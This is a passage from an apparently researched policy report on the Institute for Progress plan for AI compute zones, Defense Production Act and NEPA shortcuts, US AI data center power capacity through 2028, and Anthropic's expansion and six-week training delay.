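New reactors would come too late for the clusters the Institute for Progress had in mind. Even in the best case, a large reactor started in 2024 would not have opened until around 2030. Small modular reactors are supposed to be faster because factories make them in sections, but the first ones took 11 years from construction to operation in Russia and 9 in China. IFP still hoped that some small reactors could supplement gas within a few years.

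### The cost of uncertainty

A new power plant usually needs investors, lenders, and a customer who promises to buy the electricity. They can put a price on familiar risks, but when nobody can estimate how long a permit will take or how far costs will rise, investors demand a much higher return or stay away. IFP called this the "cost of uncertainty" and blamed it for the slow spread of new energy technology.

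Its main example was a project to supply a group of utilities in Utah with power from small reactors designed by NuScale. The first contract covered 26 percent of the output at $59 per megawatt-hour. (IFP writes "per kilowatt-hour", which must be a slip.) Material prices and interest rates then rose, and NuScale asked for $89 and a commitment to buy 80 percent. The utilities refused, and the project ended despite $1.4 billion in government funding.

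An AI company could have paid that price, which equals 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost exactly what IFP assumed an AI data center already pays. But technology companies mostly commit to buying a plant's power once it is running, which leaves the developer to finance construction. IFP preferred Amazon's approach of investing $500 million directly in X-energy, another reactor company. It wanted the government to encourage such investment by lending to new plants and shortening approvals. NuScale's experience only partly supports this plan, because faster permits would not have lowered interest rates, and the project failed despite a large federal contribution.

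### What the zones would offer and require

IFP imagined zones totaling tens to hundreds of gigawatts, on federal land, at existing nuclear sites or retiring coal plants, and in areas suited to geothermal power. An "AI data center czar" would choose the sites and coordinate the federal agencies. The czar could draw on Section 1706, a $250 billion loan guarantee program for reusing old energy sites. Concentrating projects in a few regions would reduce the number of parties who have to agree and let neighboring projects share the cost of power lines.

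In return for faster approvals, priority for equipment and help with financing, companies would have to invest in security. IFP described weak security as a market failure. A company that spends heavily to keep out Chinese state hackers falls behind competitors that do not, while much of the harm from a stolen model falls on the public. Tying security to cheaper and faster power would make the spending worthwhile for the company. The main conditions were to:

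- meet the Defense Department's strictest cybersecurity standard for contractors and the highest federal standard for unclassified cloud services;
- let each employee and program use only the data and equipment they need, with automatic monitoring;
- write software securely and use approved encryption hardware;
- protect the supply chain and guard against disloyal staff.

The government would help by screening staff, inspecting and tracking shipments, advising on foreign threats and testing the sites with simulated attacks.

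IFP acknowledged that existing standards would not stop the most capable attackers. Its zones would have required companies to meet the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, which protects against routine operations by the leading cyber powers. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) said that no AI training data center had reached this level, and asked the Defense Department to build a pilot.

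Jordan Schneider, who conducted the ChinaTalk interview, worried that China would steal models or sabotage data centers if it fell behind. Fist was more optimistic about protecting the newest models, because companies would probably use them internally before release. He expected that even these would be stolen eventually, but thought a delay would preserve the American lead. Delaying theft is a more modest and believable goal than preventing it. Schneider also objected that American AI companies need Chinese researchers, and that counterintelligence checks on all of them would ruin the industry. This objection applies to IFP's plan, which would screen everyone with access to sensitive hardware or data.

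### Priority for turbines and transformers

IFP wanted the president to use Title I of the DPA to prioritize orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear, and for parts and materials such as the steel in transformer cores. The legal basis is fairly strong. According to Dodge and Tucker (2026) in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, the law counts energy production as national defense, and courts have repeatedly upheld these powers.

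The practical benefit is less certain. According to the social media post behind IFP's claim about GE Vernova, data centers alone could fill the company's order book for ten years. If that is right, giving data centers priority would do little for them as a group. Projects in the zones would get turbines sooner, but other data centers would get them later, and the total supply would not grow until manufacturers expanded.

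The Trump administration has since used the DPA widely for energy. In March 2026 it gave the Department of Energy direct authority over energy contracts under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. The same month, the department ordered the oil company Sable to restart a pipeline that California regulators had kept closed. Justice Department lawyers argued that such an order can override state environmental and permitting rules. If the courts agree, the government could also use Title I against state obstacles to power plants, but Dodge and Tucker reported that the dispute had only just reached court.

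The government's powers under the Defense Production Act are also a risk to AI companies. In February 2026 the administration threatened to use them to make Anthropic supply an unrestricted version of Claude to the military.

### Loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law"

Title III lets the government lend to producers, buy from them or promise to buy. IFP wanted the government to use these powers to finance new power plants and to write the security conditions into the agreements. Under the U.S. Code (2023), the president cannot begin lending until an appropriations act provides money for the cost of the loans and caps their total.

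The DPA allows Title III loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thought this probably let the government skip NEPA review, and perhaps override state rules and local zoning. It conceded that this would break with practice, since DPA projects had always gone through NEPA review and federal regulations required it. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, Fist's shorter version of the plan for rebuilding.tech, proposed using the clause to waive NEPA for high-priority facilities but left out this concession.

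IFP's legal source was a paper for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank that wanted to use the same clause for clean energy. *Progressive Preemption* (Dodge, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) compared the clause with laws that apply "notwithstanding" any other law. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected NEPA claims against a bridge in the Everglades because Congress had ordered its construction with that wording. A 2007 ruling similarly protected a canal project. But a court said in 1996 that courts do not always read these "notwithstanding" clauses literally. The paper called the courts' likely reaction to a bold use of the DPA "unknowable".

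The bridge and canal rulings support IFP's reading less than they appear to, because Congress had singled out those projects, whereas officials would choose the projects under Title III. A 1991 ruling is a closer precedent because it let the secretary of transportation set aside other laws under a general power, but it concerned the disposal of ships. When the administration invested in the minerals company MP Materials in 2025, it used the Title III clause to avoid contracting laws, not environmental review. IFP's reading is plausible, but a lender would take a large risk by relying on it.

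A lawsuit could also take more time than the shortcut saved. Della Rocca warned in the ChinaTalk interview that aggressive use of national security powers makes litigation more likely, and that a court can halt a project while it hears the case. In a May 2025 talk about the plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Datta had identified lawsuits as a main cause of delay. His example was the Cardinal-Hickory transmission line, which had its first approvals by 2020 but didn't open until 2024 because of litigation. He told ChinaTalk that IFP wanted to simplify procedures and limit lawsuits, and that this could be done without eliminating environmental review.

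### Paying out loans before the review ends

IFP's safer proposal for NEPA was to create categorical exclusions for steps with little or no physical effect, such as design, site studies and buying materials. The government could then release a federal loan for a small reactor in stages as the developer met agreed milestones. Without these exclusions, the developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, licensing and early orders before the NEPA review ends and the loan can pay out. If the project fails, the developer bears the whole loss.

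Agencies already exclude some routine financial transactions in this way. An exclusion takes the Department of Energy a day or two, whereas full environmental impact statements across the government averaged 4.6 years in 2012. The plant itself would still need a review before construction. The proposal deals directly with the cost of uncertainty, but it shifts some of the possible loss to taxpayers.

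### Where federal money has gone

On 20 April 2026 President Trump signed five determinations that opened Title III support to coal, oil, gas, grid equipment and other large energy projects. Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* says they waived several of the law's usual preconditions. Energy Connects' *Trump Invokes Wartime Powers to Fund New Energy Projects* reported that factories that make gas turbines and transformers could qualify. Unlike Title I, this support could relieve the shortage by adding production. The American Public Power Association put the new money available under Title III at $1 billion, less than the government had committed to the NuScale project alone.

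Some of the money has gone to other purposes. Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) that the latest recipient was a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidize favored industries. Datta had suggested that Congress add safeguards against favoritism when it renewed the act.

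### IFP's objections to President Biden's order

President Biden had adopted part of this approach in January 2025 with Executive Order 14141, which offered Defense and Energy Department sites for AI data centers and set security requirements. IFP objected that the order had no adequate plan for the turbine shortage or for the NEPA reviews that building on federal land would trigger. It also objected to the order's requirement for new clean power. The order allowed gas plants that capture their carbon, but Fist thought that technology would come too late. Finally, IFP considered the security requirements too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

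President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 through a new order that also sped up data center permits. The revocation removed the clean power rule, as IFP wanted, but also the security requirements that IFP had wanted to strengthen.

### Cheaper power and the strength of the bargain

Anthropic thought geothermal power and solar power with batteries might prove cheapest. IFP's February 2025 plan treated solar with batteries mainly as a future competitor to gas, but IFP soon moved closer to Anthropic's view. Its March submission added sunny areas to the possible zones, and Fist told ChinaTalk that solar with storage already beat gas in many places. In his May talk, Datta urged Congress to keep the clean energy tax credits, warning that tens of gigawatts of planned projects depended on them. Congress cut the credits for solar and wind that July but kept them longer for geothermal, nuclear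 and storage.

By IFP's figures, getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. Cutting the electricity bill by a third would save a data center owner only 2 to 3 percent of the yearly hardware cost, about as much as opening ten days sooner. If developers can install solar and batteries faster than they can get turbines, the case for giving AI companies priority for turbines weakens.

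Whether companies accept the security requirements in exchange for federal help depends on how much time that help saves. Under IFP's assumptions, the hardware in a 5 GW cluster costs more than $40 billion a year, so a company would accept expensive security to open a year earlier, but very little if it could find power just as quickly on private land. A company that stayed outside the zones would also keep the cost advantage that IFP blamed for weak security. Applying security requirements to every developer of powerful models would avoid this problem but would probably need a new law.

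The government must also be willing to withhold its help. It has since offered federal land and DPA money, and the publicly reported terms for the sites mainly concern land, power and, at two Army bases, computing capacity for the military. The leases may contain unpublished security clauses, so the sites may still be protected. But there is no clear public example of a company receiving faster approval for a site in return for protecting its models to the standard IFP wanted. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that a House defense spending bill in June 2026 included language requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases.

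Fist's work moved to other subjects. IFP's page on Fist lists reports on chip exports, rare earths and research funding up to March 2026, but no title after March 2025 is about power for AI.

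## What has been built since, and whether power was the obstacle

By late 2026 the United States probably had around 30 GW of AI data center capacity and was adding enough each year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2028. No site was close to 5 GW or on course to reach it by 2028. Most new capacity had stayed in the country.

### The pace toward 50 gigawatts

AI companies rarely disclose their full capacity, so Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it from satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 it tracked 99 AI data centers, mostly American, with 15.7 GW of power for computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads brought the total to 20.4 GW. In September the sites it tracked held about 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which suggests about 46 GW worldwide. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power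 in Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers. At that share, the American total would be about 35 GW.

In early 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that American AI power demand would grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW in 2026. The firm's own analysts called the forecast very accurate in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The forecast probably leaves out cooling, as the firm's 2028 figure does. If so, the two estimates nearly agree.

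| Estimate | US AI capacity, late 2026 | Added in the latest year | Needed each year for 50 GW by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis forecast | 28 GW | about 15 GW | 11 GW |
| Scaled up from Epoch AI's sites | 35 GW | about 12 GW | 7.5 GW |

The yearly additions are rough estimates. The 15 GW figure comes from assuming that capacity grew by the same percentage every year from 2023. The 12 GW figure comes from comparing the sites Epoch tracks with its separate estimate, based on chip sales, of 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025. Spending suggests a similar pace. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The Information reports that Nvidia's chief executive has put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion. At that price, the budget would buy at least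 13 GW, though some of it would be abroad.

NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* gives a much lower count. It reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, which would leave little more than 6 GW opening on time. At that pace, the country would fall short of 50 GW. But AI capacity can also grow when owners put AI chips into existing buildings, and other forecasts for 2026 are higher. Goldman Sachs expected demand from American data centers of every kind to rise by 10 GW that year, and S&P's 451 Research expected 14 GW, according to Quartz (2026).

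Forecasters also disagree about the next few years. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. Growth from 28 GW to that level at a constant percentage rate would pass 50 GW during 2028. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW for all American data centers in 2030, about half of it for AI, in *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). If the AI share grew to 59 GW in equal yearly steps, it would reach only 44 to 47 GW by the end of 2028. However, BloombergNEF counts rented data center space separately, and some of that space may also hold AI chips.

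Anthropic's July 2025 forecast of 50 GW by 2028 looks about right. Its March 2025 target of 50 *additional* gigawatts by 2027 was far too ambitious. Meeting it even by the end of 2027 would require adding more than 20 GW in that year alone.

Figures for all data centers can make the country look much closer to 50 GW, or well past it. For 2026, Goldman Sachs gives 41 GW and 451 Research gives 75.8 GW. Much of that gap may be the difference between the power data centers use and the larger capacity they reserve. Berkeley Lab's latest report forecasts that data centers will use 464 TWh in 2028, an average of 53 GW, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of American electricity (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*).

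### The largest sites

The largest operating AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also lists the sites that will be largest when complete, counting only projects that are under construction and have a good chance of being finished.

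| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Epoch normally adds 20 percent for overheads at the largest cloud companies, which would bring Fairwater's draw to about 2.7 GW. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and even an underestimate of that size would put the site at only 3.8 GW. SB Energy's much larger Ohio campus will not start to open until 2028.

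The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that pace a 5 GW site would open in early 2028, so the projects now under construction are behind the trend. The fastest builders go from empty land to an operating data center in under two years. To have 5 GW by the end of 2028, a company would have to start building almost immediately and build far more than anyone has yet built in that time.

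Anthropic's projection that a training run would need 5 GW in 2028 was probably early, by a year at most. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use computing power equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At Colossus 2's efficiency, that would take about 2.1 GW of IT power, close to Anthropic's revised estimate of 2 GW for 2027. The power needed for frontier training has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues it will reach about 4 GW in late 2028. Ostrovsky's projection of 10 GW by the end of the decade implies less, about 2.5 GW in 2028 if the 10 GW arrives in 2030.

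A company could also run such a job without a 5 GW site. Epoch has outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

### Whether new capacity went abroad

IFP had warned that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad. In Epoch's 2025 survey, the United States had 75 percent of AI supercomputing power and China had 15 percent. No equally good figure exists for late 2026, but cloud computing as a whole has moved further toward the United States over the past two years. Fifteen of the 20 largest markets for the biggest cloud companies' data centers are now American, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*.

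The permitting reforms of 2025 cannot explain much of this. The large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 secured their power in 2022 and 2023, according to Pandey and colleagues. That was before both the reforms and the rush for grid connections. Sites opening from 2027 will be a better test of IFP's warning.

BloombergNEF's figures show how the warning could still come true. Chip sales imply that the world will add 325 GW of AI capacity between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW (about 64 percent) in the United States. But BloombergNEF expects energy constraints to leave the country 63 GW short of that 207 GW. If all of the missing capacity went abroad, the American share would fall to about 44 percent. Some of it might not, because companies could also buy fewer chips or replace old ones sooner.

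China has built many new power plants but has only a fifth as much AI supercomputing capacity as the United States. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China and have probably held it back more than any shortage of power.

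### How new sites get their power

At the end of 2025, nearly every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's xAI ran on grid power. Getting more power from the grid is slow. In Texas, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, but barely more than one gigawatt had won approval in a year. Many requests are speculative, since developers apply to several utilities at once. In mid-2024 the Ohio utility AEP had 35 GW of requests, and 68 percent of them came from developers who did not control the land. Speculative requests exaggerate demand and delay the serious projects behind them in the queue.

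BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. AI alone needs 7.5 to 11 GW a year to reach 50 GW on time, so some of its power will probably have to come from on-site plants. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by renting truck-mounted gas turbines. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a site in Texas.

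Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56 percent of that capacity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects 15 to 27 GW to be running by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. Satellite tracking for the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found many of the projects still at an early stage. It is also hard for an isolated gas plant to follow the large, fast swings in an AI data center's power use. Batteries can absorb those swings, and the IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

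Data centers could also get more out of the existing grid by using less power when demand peaks. The grid could supply another 76 GW if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee 2025), a Goldman Sachs analysis, puts the potential at 76 to 126 GW. Even the lower figure is more than AI would need to add to reach 50 GW. However, owners of expensive chips have little reason to idle them, and *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no framework pays large users to cut demand when power is scarce. Anthropic says it is investing in systems to cut demand at such times at its own sites.

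### The dispute over the bottleneck

Epoch's analysts argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think because AI companies can afford it. Small gas turbines and engines cost $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed, so a gigawatt of on-site generation costs up to $2 billion, or 4 percent of the cost of a $50 billion data center. Spare units and fuel add to the cost, but Pandey and colleagues put the revenue from a gigawatt of AI computing at $10 to $12 billion a year. Opening six months earlier would therefore earn $5 to $6 billion, more than the whole power plant costs.

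CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but cannot get it to the data centers. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh said in Fortune (2026) that access to power was probably the biggest obstacle, or at least one of the top five.

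Money cannot remove all of the delay. Turbines based on jet engines take 18 to 36 months to arrive, so one ordered in December 2026 might not run until 2028 or 2029. An air permit for an on-site plant can take a year or more, even in Texas. Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months, according to NYU DRI. A rich company can avoid some of these waits by renting turbines or paying for a site that already has a connection, but that does not help the industry as a whole unless manufacturers and utilities expand.

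According to BloombergNEF, the largest cloud companies take 5.3 years to develop a data center, including 3 years before construction starts. Other developers take 8.4 years, including 5.7 before construction. Construction takes only 2.3 to 2.7 years, so most of the time, and most of the gap between the two groups, comes from the earlier stage, when developers arrange land, permits and power. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on approvals, though the figures do not separate permits from other causes of delay. Inexperience may be one of those causes, since companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest projects.

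Local opposition also delays construction. By February 2026, at least six states had introduced bills to pause new data centers, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*. On-site gas plants can make residents angrier because they pollute the air nearby. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed turbines for its first Colossus data center. For later turbines, xAI went to neighboring Mississippi, which approved a gigawatt-scale plant when Tennessee could not deliver on time.

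Chips may become a tighter limit than power. According to a summary titled *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects a severe shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI chips depend on, and thinks American power can grow by 20 GW a year. That rate would be more than enough for 50 GW. BloombergNEF's 63 GW shortfall suggests instead that a lack of power will leave chips unused, but that figure is for 2033. Power could be manageable through 2028 and still become the main limit later.

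Finance could also slow construction. Going from 35 to 50 GW would cost about $750 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that investment by five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they increasingly have to borrow. So far lenders have been willing. Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt raised for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. But Google or the chip company Broadcom backs most of that debt, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips. On the loan for chips, investors charged 5.75 percent interest on the largest part, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 percent on a riskier part without that support. Smaller AI companies without such partners may find it much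 harder to borrow.

Trouble getting power has slowed many projects and pushed some toward expensive on-site gas generation, but American AI capacity has still roughly doubled in a year.

### Who pays for the electricity

A new data center can raise household electricity bills if other customers pay for the power lines and plants it needs. It can also lower them if the grid has spare capacity, because the utility then spreads its fixed costs over more sales. A 2025 Berkeley Lab study found that state-level growth in electricity use was associated with lower average retail prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

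In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher than a year before. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some industry observers instead blame the grid operator's flawed demand forecasts. They point to Texas, where prices rose much less. Texas also has many new data centers, but it relies less on forecasts to set prices. Household bills rise by less than wholesale prices because they also cover local wires and other costs.

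In February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover electricity price increases caused by its data centers. It said it would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect them and try to bring enough new generation online to match their demand. Until that generation is running, Anthropic will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much the data centers raise prices, and will cover the increase. Payments for grid upgrades are easy to check because utilities bill for them. The effect on market prices is much harder to measure, as the argument over the 2026 increase shows.

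The promise applies directly to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners for its own use. For space it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was exploring ways to address the effects. The gap is significant because Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the first Colossus data center in Memphis, which SpaceXAI owns.

### Anthropic's own data centers and the training delay

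Anthropic has spread its own expansion over many sites. It is developing five of them with the data center company Fluidstack, and these will have a combined 1.43 GW of IT power. The largest, Meridian Arc, will have 0.43 GW. Several developers are building the five sites at once, which lets Anthropic use land, permits and grid connections that those companies already have. A separate $34.5 billion loan pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years.

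Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The company plans more than 15 GW for 2028. If all of that were in the United States, it would be almost a third of the 50 GW Anthropic forecast for the whole American industry.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. Amodei said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress for AI rules, including a speed limit. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

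The delay affects one training run and does not cancel any data centers. Anthropic still owes its lease payments, and it can use the chips for customers or smaller experiments. But the essay weakens Anthropic's 2025 argument for urgency, which warned that building delays could cause the country to lose its lead. Amodei now thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills aimed at restraining China, including one on chip security (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If the country can safely take six weeks for caution, a data center that opens six weeks late is less of a threat to national security than Anthropic's earlier warnings implied. The argument for building in the United States still holds, because Congress can more easily enforce a speed limit on clusters within its jurisdiction.
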